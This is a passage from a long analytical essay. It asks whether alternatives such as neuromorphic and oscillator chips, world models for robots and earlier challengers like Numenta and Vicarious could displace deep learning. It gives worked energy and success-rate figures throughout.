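TabPFN is a deep learning model, but it has followed the pattern that people hope to see in a successor to deep learning. It was useful on small tables first and then moved up to larger ones, where boosted trees had been the standard choice. Its first version could handle only 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and it could assign rows to categories but not predict quantities. Later versions raised the limit to 10,000 rows, then 100,000, then a million.

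SAT solvers are improving, but only at the same kind of problem. A solver that is twice as fast still can't summarize a letter, because nobody can express what makes a good summary in logical clauses. Integer programming and classical planning have the same limit, because they also need an exact statement of the problem. Most of the work people give to language models doesn't come with one. To spread further, these methods need a way to turn ordinary requests into exact problems, and a language model is the obvious tool for that.

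Formal proof has moved furthest toward harder problems, from textbook exercises to the Riemann hypothesis. But Lean already checked proofs exactly when van Doorn needed weeks to formalize a page, and most of the progress since then has come from neural networks that are better at proposing proofs. Program synthesis could apply to a wider range of tasks, because a program can in principle do anything a computer can. It is the only method here that could plausibly become a general rival to deep learning, but Ndea's version would depend on a neural network to make the search for programs manageable. It would be a successor only if it no longer needed that network.

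The question is therefore settled for hybrids such as AlphaProof and integer-programming solvers with neural helpers, where the networks do the learning. It is not quite settled when a language model writes a solver that then runs without it. *ReaComp* (2026) turns records of a language model's reasoning into reusable solvers that handle many tasks alone, leaving the language model available for harder ones. If using a language model cost 4 cents a task and having one write a solver cost $200, the solver would pay for itself after 5,000 tasks, ignoring its small running cost.

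Solvers of this kind could take a lot of repetitive work from the laboratories' models, and perhaps some revenue from the laboratories. But customers would still need a language model for each new kind of task, so the laboratories would keep the work that requires learning. They would lose that work only if the solvers, or the programs that search for them, began to handle unfamiliar tasks without a neural network.

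## Edge devices and brain-inspired chips as an entry market

A vibration sensor on a factory pump can't hold a large language model, and its battery would soon run down if it sent all its data to a model elsewhere. Buyers of such edge devices, which sit at the edge of a network, care about energy per inference (one run of a trained model), response time, and chip size. Frontier laboratories mostly compete on other things. This makes small devices look like a classic foothold market, as desktop computers were for the 5.25-inch disk drive.

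A common coin cell, the CR2032, holds about 225 milliamp-hours at 3 volts:

0.225 × 3 × 3,600 ≈ 2,430 joules.

To run for a year, a device can draw only 77 microwatts on average. Suppose it listens for a spoken command, and its microphone, clock and memory together use only 20 microwatts. If it checks the sound once a second, it can use 57 microjoules for each inference. Sending the sound to a data center would take far more energy. One second of speech is about 256,000 bits, so a short-range radio that used 10 nanojoules a bit would need 2,560 microjoules to send it, and sending every second of sound would drain the battery in 11 days.

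### The hardware lottery

A market for low-power chips could also change which methods researchers find promising. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title term to mean that an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s moved data to and from memory through one narrow channel, which made them slow at the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Some groups built special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they had too few users to pay for further versions. Deep learning became practical only with graphics chips, which the video game market had paid for. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

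Today's chips favor deep learning, and some kinds of deep learning more than others. Capsule networks, designed to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so chip makers preferred to optimize for models that already had commercial uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage.

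A different chip could reverse a comparison between two networks. In an invented example, an ordinary network needs 1 million operations to recognize a sound. A rival network has 2 million connections and runs for ten steps, but only 1 percent of its connections carry a signal at each step. If each connection takes one operation, the rival needs 20 million operations on a chip that processes every connection at every step, but only 200,000 on a chip that processes just the connections carrying a signal.

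| | Chip that processes every connection | Chip that processes only active connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all connections active | 1 million operations | 1 million operations |
| Rival network | 20 million | 200,000 |

If each operation takes the same energy, the rival uses 20 times as much energy on the first chip and a fifth as much on the second. A researcher who had only the first chip would probably abandon the rival. But its advantage on the second chip is fragile and would disappear if 5 percent of the connections were active.

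### How a spiking chip computes

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, try to exploit this kind of sparse activity. Many of them use spiking neurons. Each neuron keeps a charge that leaks away over time and rises when a spike arrives:

new charge = 0.9 × old charge + weight of each connection that has just carried a spike.

When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and its charge resets to zero. With a threshold of 1 and a connection weight of 0.4, three spikes in consecutive steps raise the charge to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, and the neuron fires. If the same three spikes arrive four steps apart, more charge leaks away between them, so it reaches only 0.83 and the neuron does not fire. The timing of the spikes therefore carries information.

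In event-driven computing, a spike also triggers computation. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message to the neurons connected to it, and only those neurons update their charge. The rest of the chip can stay nearly idle. A camera pointed at an empty corridor would cause very little activity until somebody walked in.

In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in Nature, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) list several advantages of neuromorphic chips over conventional AI chips. One is sparse activity. Another is keeping memory and computation close together, which saves the energy needed to move data between them. A third is local learning, which saves the energy needed to send errors back through many layers. They also say that these features are not a magical solution, and that engineers could achieve the same savings without copying the brain.

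Spiking networks are hard to train by gradient descent because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction for improvement. Researchers often still use gradient descent by treating the firing threshold as a smooth slope during training. They can also use it to train an ordinary network, then convert that network into a spiking one.

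### What the working chips have done

In 2018, Peter Blouw and colleagues at Applied Brain Research, a company separate from Intel, tested Intel's first Loihi chip on recognizing a spoken phrase. Their neural network got about 94 percent of cases right and used about 270 microjoules per inference beyond what the chip uses when idle. An Nvidia graphics chip used roughly 110 times as much energy for the same task. They had trained the network by gradient descent on ordinary hardware before moving it to Loihi.

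Intel has since built much larger systems. Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons across 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, consists of many small processors and can run both spiking and ordinary networks. Kudithipudi and colleagues list a recently announced version with 5.2 billion neurons. Neuron counts measure the size of the hardware, not what it can be trained to do.

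Language models have run on both kinds of chip. In 2023 a small recurrent model running on SpiNNaker 2 matched the accuracy of an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model with 370 million weights that avoids matrix multiplication. Its main weights can be only −1, 0 or 1, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input. In preliminary measurements by its developers, it processed text up to three times as fast as transformers running on a graphics chip for small devices, and used about half the energy. That is a useful gain, but it was measured on a small model, and DeepSeek's V3 has about 1,800 times as many weights.

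IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory beside computation, as spiking chips do, but does not use spikes. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards running a language model with 3 billion weights were 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the fastest graphics chip in the comparison. The weights must fit in the chips' own memory, about 200 megabytes each, so a model the size of V3 would need well over a thousand chips.

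Two companies sell products for the foothold market. The Dutch company Innatera introduced a spiking microcontroller called Pulsar in 2025 and claims the chip can classify background sounds using 400 microwatts. At that power, a coin cell would last about 70 days. The Australian company BrainChip sells Akida, which runs converted networks and can learn new categories in its last layer. BrainChip had less than $1 million of revenue in 2024, so its sales can hardly have paid for much further development.

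A low-power chip can also lose much of its advantage as it moves upmarket. Suppose fetching a weight from memory takes 100 units of energy and computing with it takes 1. A sensor with a conventional chip serves one user, so it uses 101 units. A data center can fetch the weight once for 100 users, so it uses only 2 units per user. If a neuromorphic chip needs only 1 unit because it never has to fetch the weight, it is about 100 times as efficient in the sensor but only twice as efficient in the data center.

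Data center operators would still welcome a twofold saving, and the frontier laboratories would buy a chip that offered it, as long as it ran their models. The chip might hurt Nvidia, but it would be a sustaining innovation for the laboratories.

### Ordinary networks on microcontrollers

Deep learning, the incumbent method, already works in very small devices. Engineers cut the memory an ordinary network needs to a quarter by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. For example, they might round a weight of 0.4236 to 0.42 and store it as the whole number 42. They can also remove connections that make little difference. The resulting network fits on a microcontroller, the cheap processor inside a thermostat or toy.

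MLPerf Tiny, a set of tests that the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2021, measures how well this works. Its four tasks are recognizing spoken keywords, detecting a person in a picture, sorting small images into categories, and detecting unusual machine noises. In the keyword test, a network of about 50 kilobytes must be at least 90 percent accurate. The table applies two of the results to the coin-cell device from the start of this section.

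| System | Energy per inference | Battery life at one inference a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microcontroller, reference entry, 2021 | 7,370 microjoules | 4 days |
| Syntiant NDP120, 2022 | 35 microjoules | 17 months |

The first result shows why neuromorphic chips seemed to have an opportunity to compete with ordinary microcontrollers. Syntiant, an American company, took away much of that opportunity with a small chip designed for ordinary neural networks. The chip used about an eighth as much energy as Loihi had in 2018. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different recordings and measured energy differently, and Loihi was a research chip that had to do many other things.

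Spiking chips may still be better for signals that rarely change, or for tasks where a delay of a few milliseconds matters. But an entrant in this market has to beat a cheap product that is already good enough for many buyers.

The makers of ordinary chips also share software and trained models. UTSA (2025), the university of the review's lead author, reports that the researchers expect a range of neuromorphic designs for different uses, with no single standard. This variety makes technical sense, but Hooker says a lack of shared software was one reason the neural network chips of the 1980s and 1990s made little progress.

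### Un-0 and computing with oscillators

Some companies want to move further from conventional computing by using a physical process to do the calculation. Unconventional AI, led by the former Intel executive Naveen Rao, has raised $475 million to develop chips that work this way. In June 2026 it released Un-0, a family of six image generators based on oscillators, devices that repeat a cycle like a metronome. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) reports that Un-0 simulates the oscillators in software on ordinary hardware.

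Un-0 uses the Kuramoto model, which *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) relates to synchronized fireflies and power grids. Each oscillator has a phase, its position in the cycle, and pulls on the phases of the others:

speed of phase *i* = own frequency + sum over *j* of strength*ᵢⱼ* × sin(phase *j* − phase *i*).

Suppose two oscillators pull on each other with strength *K* and their natural frequencies differ by *D*. They settle into a common rhythm with a fixed gap between their phases, where sin(gap) = *D* ÷ 2*K*. If *K* and *D* are both 1, the gap is 30 degrees. If *D* is more than twice *K*, they never settle. With thousands of oscillators and a different strength for each pair, the same process can produce complicated patterns.

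To make an image, Un-0 starts most of its oscillators at random phases. A smaller group has phases that represent a category, such as trains, and pulls the others toward a pattern suited to that category. After a set time, the program records the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Training adjusts the oscillators' frequencies and the strengths of the connections between them.

The usual score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), is lower when they resemble real ones more closely. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports that Un-0's score on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. The company acknowledges that conventional generators still make better images and need fewer parameters. Its thousandfold energy saving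 is a goal for future chips, so nobody can measure it yet.

In *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed Un-0's design to suit real hardware better. Un-0 needs different connections for each category, which would mean reprogramming part of a chip whenever the category changed. The new design keeps all connections fixed and gives each oscillator one adjustable nudge per category. With 4,096 oscillators, its best score was 5.37, compared with 8.86 for Un-0 on a similar measure. They took Un-0's scores from the company and did not rerun its models.

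They also tested how much the oscillators contribute. The full system averaged 5.41 over three runs. When they replaced the oscillators with random numbers and an adjustment for each category, it averaged 10.14. Oscillators with random, untrained connections were barely better, at 10.02. Training the connections therefore improves the images, but the decoder, an ordinary convolutional network, can make a rough image without the oscillators.

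The decoder also uses most of the energy. For a related design based on "spins", values that settle between −1 and 1, Sun and colleagues project that the physical part would use about 0.11 microjoules per image, while the whole system would use 5.9 microjoules even with an efficient chip for the decoder. About 98 percent of the energy would go to a conventional network, so making the physical part more efficient would save almost no energy.

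These figures come from circuit simulations. The detailed test had 64 spins, which form 2,016 pairs, while 4,096 spins form about 8.4 million. In simulation, quality barely changed when each connection had only 5 bits of precision and 5 percent random error, which is encouraging because analog circuits are imprecise. The next step is to build the chip and measure it.

### Extropic's random bits

Extropic, another American startup, builds what it calls thermodynamic chips. Their basic circuit uses electrical noise to switch at random between 0 and 1, and an input changes the odds:

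chance of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−input)).

An input of 0 gives a circuit a 50 percent chance of outputting a 1, and an input of 2 raises that chance to 88 percent. When many of these circuits influence each other's inputs, some combinations of bits become much more common than others. A trained chip would produce combinations that represent plausible images. A conventional chip can do the same, but it has to calculate every random choice.

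Extropic showed a small prototype chip in 2025. In a 2026 paper in npj Unconventional Computing, the company estimated that a full system could match graphics chips on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. That number is a projection for a larger device, not a measurement of the prototype.

### Whether any of them learns differently

Most of these systems save energy when a trained network runs, and leave the training to conventional chips.

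| System | Basis of the energy figure | How it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi, keyword test | outside test on a chip | gradient descent on other hardware |
| Loihi 2, language model | developers' test on a chip | gradient descent on other hardware |
| NorthPole | IBM's test on chips | gradient descent on other hardware |
| Un-0 | none, only a goal | adjustment of a simulated system |
| Sun and colleagues | circuit simulation | gradient descent on other hardware |
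| Extropic | projection | gradients estimated from random samples |

Running a network trained by gradient descent on an unusual chip doesn't make it a successor to deep learning. The oscillator models look less like deep learning, but simulating them step by step is much like running a network of many layers that share the same weights. The system that Sun and colleagues built and Un-0 are therefore both probably changes within deep learning.

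Extropic's method is a borderline case, like Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, because it follows a gradient but doesn't need backpropagation. The change to each connection can be calculated by comparing how often the two bits it links are on together in the training data and in the model's own samples.

Bösch, Roeder and colleagues (2025) go further by having a physical system supply its own learning signal. They calculate the change to each connection from measured forces or the system's observed motion, using information available at that connection. They trained a 12 × 12 network of oscillators to draw the digits 0 and 1. The rule still follows a gradient, and the task is far easier than any commercial one, but the method could lead to machines that learn without a data center.

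On-device learning could provide a better foothold than low power alone. A hearing aid that adapted to its owner's voice, or a pump sensor that learned the sounds of its own pump, would do something a fixed network can't. Akida does this in a limited way by adjusting its last layer. But the rest of its network learned its features by gradient descent, and an ordinary microcontroller can also retrain a last layer.

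Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment" and point out that it might need little hardware, since AlexNet used only two graphics chips. They also suggest that sparse activity could give neuromorphic models a steeper scaling curve. If so, their advantage would grow with size, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, and might outweigh the savings that data centers get from serving many users at once.

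A local learning rule could realistically spread beyond the sensor market if it trained language models on neuromorphic chips and their error fell faster than a transformer's for each tenfold increase in energy. This would be true even if the largest model was still worse than those that laboratories sell. The models would have to be trained from scratch, without backpropagation or a copy of a conventionally trained network. Their developers would need to train them at several sizes, perhaps from 10 million to 1 billion weights, and let outsiders measure their accuracy and total energy use, including training.

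## Robotics as an entry market

People who doubt today's AI methods often suggest robotics as a field where a different method could prove useful. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there was no comparable record of how hands move, so somebody has to collect robot data on purpose. A robot also has to act on what it perceives, and it must compute quickly enough to respond to something like a falling cup. Its mistakes break things and can hurt people, which limits learning by trial and error. And since no two kitchens are alike, a useful robot should keep learning where it works.

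A method that learned a new household task from an hour of practice could therefore find customers even if it couldn't write a sentence, which would make robotics a new-market foothold. Transformer compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a license, with Waymo's self-driving software, which has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. This comparison overstates the teenager's advantage, because the teenager had already spent about sixteen years learning how things move and Waymo's software may not have needed all those miles, but the gap is still very large.

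### Planning with equations

The older way to control a robot is to give it the laws of physics. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail toward a cup. Software first works out from the camera image how far away the cup is. The controller then predicts the gripper's motion with equations such as

new speed = old speed + (force ÷ mass) × time step

new position = old position + new speed × time step.

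The program searches for the series of forces that brings the gripper to the cup with the least error and effort, applies only the first force, measures again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control. It needs no demonstrations, and frequent replanning corrects small errors. For example, if the gripper weighs twice as much as the value used in the program, it speeds up half as much as expected, and the next plan starts from its measured position.

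Model-based control is limited because someone has to supply the equations, much as someone has to give a SAT solver an exact statement of its problem. It works best where engineers can describe the robot and its surroundings well. Soft objects are harder to describe, since a crumpled shirt can fold in countless ways and a program can't predict how an unfamiliar bag will sag.

### Copying people's movements

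A vision-language-action model replaces the equations with a neural network. Its inputs are camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and its output is a series of movements. In the basic form of training, people operate robots by remote control while a computer records what the cameras saw and how the robot moved. Gradient descent then reduces

error = difference between the network's movement and the person's movement.

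π0.7, which the American startup Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, combines a 4-billion-weight language model with a smaller network of 860 million weights that produces the movements. The language model is Google's open Gemma 3, so this entrant built on an incumbent's work. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the training data also records how fast and how well each demonstration went, which lets the company learn from failed attempts as well as good ones.

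π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced operators did about as well on their first try with that robot. Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer went less smoothly. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time without guidance and 95 percent of the time when a person talked it through the steps.

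It is hard to say how new the air-fryer task was. The company found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and The Decoder noticed that a public dataset used in training shows a robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The company's paper, *π0.7* (2026), acknowledges that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argues that this is what generalization is. That's a fair point if a customer only wants the potato cooked, but it is less reassuring if the next appliance doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data.

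Tests of an earlier model, π0.5, suggest that unfamiliar tasks are still a serious problem. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), it succeeded in an average of 24 percent of attempts at tasks missing from its training. Even on tasks from its training, its scores ranged from 100 percent for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting an object onto a square peg. *GAE* (2025), which proposes its own remedy, says that such models often memorize particular movements and do much worse when the camera, the room or the objects change.

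### Predicting the result of an action

A world model predicts what will happen next, and a robot can use one to compare actions before trying them. This resembles model-predictive control, except that a network learns the predictions from data. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a world model that researchers at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict its own summary of the missing parts, a list of numbers called features. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

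Watching video doesn't reveal what a robot's own movements will do. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a transformer with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's position. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program then looks for the movement with the lowest value of

cost = difference between predicted features after the movement and features of the goal picture.

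It tries 800 random movements, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement found, and the camera takes another picture.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an early vision-language-action model that they had further trained on the same robot dataset.

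| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rate behind a score of 65 percent could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. The advantage over Octo is still clear on most tasks, and 62 hours is very little robot data.

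The system was also slow, taking 16 seconds on a gaming graphics chip to choose each movement, so the 18 movements allowed for a pick-and-place task required almost five minutes of computing. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. They also had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10¹⁸ eighteen-step plans.

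These approaches are already merging. Conventional controllers carried out the movements that V-JEPA 2 chose, and π0.7 uses a small world model to generate images of intermediate goals. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) combines prediction and action in one network, which succeeded in 93.5 percent of attempts at 50 simulated two-armed tasks. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), from the DeepCybo team, takes a similar approach and draws all the physical training data for its first stage from videos of people. It reports measured results for scene understanding but only examples of movements.

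### From light bulbs to car factories

Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, and with it control of a humanoid's whole body instead of only the upper half. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the company's own test results, which vary a great deal:

| Hardware | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
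| | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, five-fingered Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Close a trash bag | 44% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

Version 2.5 followed in November. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that it succeeded 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task. If the success rate for screwing in a light bulb doubled, it would be 72 percent. The company combined real demonstrations, 5,000 hours of touch data, and thousands of simulated trials that its Gemini 4 Argon model generated from camera recordings.

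The most impressive result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays for each car. They succeeded 96 percent of the time. If failures were independent, robots with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes DeepMind's Kanishka Rao saying the last 4 percent will be difficult. The model also runs in the cloud, which delays its reactions.

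In October Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other companies adapt its latest models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an unoccupied wheel loader that fills a dump truck in commercial use in Utah. Another customer, Almond, got its robot to smooth the edges of parts after four days of work with the service. When a robot fails, the customer collects more demonstrations, retrains the model on Physical Intelligence's computers and tries again. The robot improves, but people decide what it should learn and when, so this falls short of learning on the job.

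### Watching and doing

Yann LeCun, whose group built the check readers of the 1990s, thinks language models will never understand the physical world well enough. He argued at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Rough arithmetic makes the claim plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that is about 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on about half as much data, 14.8 trillion fragments of text at four bytes each.

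But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, since most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-authored, fits his argument poorly. It trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and the robot it controlled still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Training on a lot of video evidently isn't enough by itself, at least with this design.

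LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. It had no product or research result of its own at that point, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published VL-JEPA in December 2025, a model that reportedly matched slightly larger ones at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says AMI is not a typical startup that could have revenue in six months, because the project "starts with fundamental research". V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers trained by gradient descent, so if AMI succeeds with a larger version, it will have replaced language models in robots with another kind of deep learning.

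David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton put more weight on doing than on watching. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that human data will soon limit AI, and that future systems should learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton had already worked out one way to learn during a task, temporal-difference learning, with Andrew Barto in the 1980s:

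new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate).

Suppose a robot estimates that it has a 50 percent chance of unlocking a door. It turns its wrist, the key slides in further, and it now estimates the chance at 70 percent. With a step size of 0.1 and no reward yet, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 percent, so it learns before the attempt has succeeded or failed.

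Sutton later proposed a design called OaK, in which a system sets itself small goals, learns to reach each one, and uses what it learned to plan. The design needs networks that can keep learning without forgetting, which his company, Oak Lab, is trying to build. The best results for learning from experience still come from games and formal mathematics, where a program can fail millions of times with almost no consequences. Robot companies have already adopted part of the idea within deep learning. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and says that its π0.7 model matches all of these specialists.

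### AXIOM's ten games

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a real departure from deep learning, developed by the company VERSES. It has no neural network and doesn't use gradient descent. It plays simple video games by dividing each picture into objects and building up a small library of ways in which they move. For a ball that falls three pixels per frame, one entry would be

next height = height − 3.

Other parts of the program learn which events bring points and when an object switches from one motion to another, for example when a ball nears a paddle. If no existing entry explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar entries, so that several misses can become the general rule that letting the ball reach the bottom loses points. It chooses its moves by predicting their results.

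VERSES compared AXIOM with two deep learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games it had created for the test. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn. The table gives total points, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
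| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the best average in six games, tied for best in two and came last in two, although the paper's text says it matched or beat both rivals in every game. It used at most 1.6 million adjustable values, while DreamerV3 used 420 million. This is good evidence that a method without gradient descent can learn some things quickly.

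But the test involved no robots, and the games suited AXIOM. Every object was a single-colored shape moving along a smooth path, and VERSES had built in the assumption that the world consists of such objects. A patterned mug in a pile of dishes would be much harder to separate from its surroundings. The deep learning systems also improved with more practice in the games where they had looked no better than random, so AXIOM's lead may shrink as practice increases. VERSES acknowledges that engineers had to supply the basic assumptions, and it leaves harder games such as Atari's to future work. It has published the code and the games, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

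### A foothold with Google already in it

Robotics has several features of a good entry market, but the incumbents aren't neglecting it. Google DeepMind uses its newest general model to train its robots. Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture fund have invested in AMI Labs. Physical Intelligence was in talks in October 2026 at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). A newcomer with a better method would have to compete with these companies for customers and engineers from the start.

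A more reliable robot would also be a sustaining innovation, because Mercedes-Benz already wants fewer failures, and under Christensen's theory incumbents would have the advantage there. A better opening might be a robot that was clumsier and slower at first but learned its owner's tasks without a cloud service or an engineer. Even this opening is narrowing, since DeepMind has a version of its model that runs on the robot without a network connection, and says its models can adapt to a new robot body within hours.

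Robots still often fail at unfamiliar tasks and delicate finger work, and π0.7 can't carry out a long job from a single command. Exame and Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* both point out that there is no standard test for such systems, so a better challenger would have trouble proving its superiority.

A fair test would put identical robot arms in, say, ten kitchens that none of the developers had seen. Each system would get one hour of practice on every new task, and outsiders would count its successes on both the new tasks and those learned the week before. The result would matter if a system that used no many-layered network trained by gradient descent, even for vision, clearly beat the best vision-language-action model given the same practice time. It would matter much more if the lead held or grew when both had a hundred hours.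 A smaller first step would be for AXIOM or a similar system to learn to handle ordinary objects through a real camera.

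## What became of earlier challengers to neural networks and transformers

AXIOM is one of many methods that have beaten neural networks on a small test. To find out what usually happens to such methods, this section looks at ten earlier challengers, chosen by a rule so that the most famous failures don't skew the answer. Each appeared after about 2005 and was covered by a leading journal or the general or technology press. Their supporters offered them as replacements for neural networks or for a central part of them, such as backpropagation or attention. Three were designed to do without deep learning altogether, and the other seven still used neural networks.

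### Numenta, Vicarious and Bayesian program learning

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, started Numenta in 2005 to build AI from a theory of the cortex. Like Byrnes, he thought the cortex repeats one basic circuit everywhere. Numenta's first program learned sequences with a local rule, in which an active cell strengthened its connections from cells that had been active a moment earlier. In a 2016 test on New York taxi demand, it predicted about as well as an LSTM and adapted faster when the researchers changed the pattern. Numenta sold software that spotted odd behavior on company servers, but few people had a reason to switch to a method that predicted only about as well as LSTMs. By 2023 the company was selling software to run transformers on Intel processors.

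The cortical theory continues in the Thousand Brains Project, which Numenta launched in 2024 with money from the Gates Foundation. Its program, Monty, stores each object as a set of features and their positions. If a sensor detects a curved rim and then a handle five centimeters lower, Monty rules out every object that lacks those two features at that distance. Several sensors can pool their remaining candidates. A 2025 evaluation used 77 simulated household objects. If each touch ruled out three-quarters of the candidates, about three touches would identify the object. Monty can also learn new objects without forgetting old ones, but recognizing household objects is a far more limited ability than those of language models.

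Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, left to start Vicarious in 2010. Its recursive cortical network represented a letter as a flexible arrangement of outlines and surfaces. Given a distorted string, it searched for the combination of letters that best explained the whole picture, including where they overlapped. George and his colleagues reported in Science in 2017 that it solved 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites used to keep out automated programs. It also beat neural networks at reading text in photographs, with 1/300 as much training data.

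But Google researchers had already trained a convolutional network to read the hardest reCAPTCHAs with 99.8 percent accuracy. Training images of letters are easy to produce, so a model that needed fewer of them had little advantage. Vicarious moved into warehouse robots, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million. George and other researchers joined DeepMind.

Bayesian program learning, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in Science in 2015, treats a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. Given one picture, it looks for the strokes with the highest value of

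P(strokes) × P(picture given strokes).

The first term favors common strokes, which the program learns from other alphabets. In the main test, the program saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find another copy of it among 20 characters. It got 3.3 percent wrong, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 8 percent for the better of two neural networks. Two years later, a neural network that worked only from pixels got 1.5 percent wrong.

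Bayesian program learning and Vicarious's network both needed little data because their designers had built in a short description of what a character is. Nobody could write an equally short description of a dog or a legal argument. In 2023, Lake himself worked with Marco Baroni to train a transformer on thousands of small puzzles, and it learned to combine new words much as people do.

### Capsules, forward-forward and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

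Geoffrey Hinton has twice proposed replacing part of deep learning, which he helped to establish. In a capsule network, which he introduced with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017, small groups of units predict the position of a larger object. If the groups for an eye and a mouth predict a face in the same place, the network strengthens their connections to the group for the face. If the group for a chair leg predicts a face somewhere else, the network weakens its connection. Their capsule network misclassified 0.25 percent of MNIST digits. On pairs of overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for an ordinary convolutional network.

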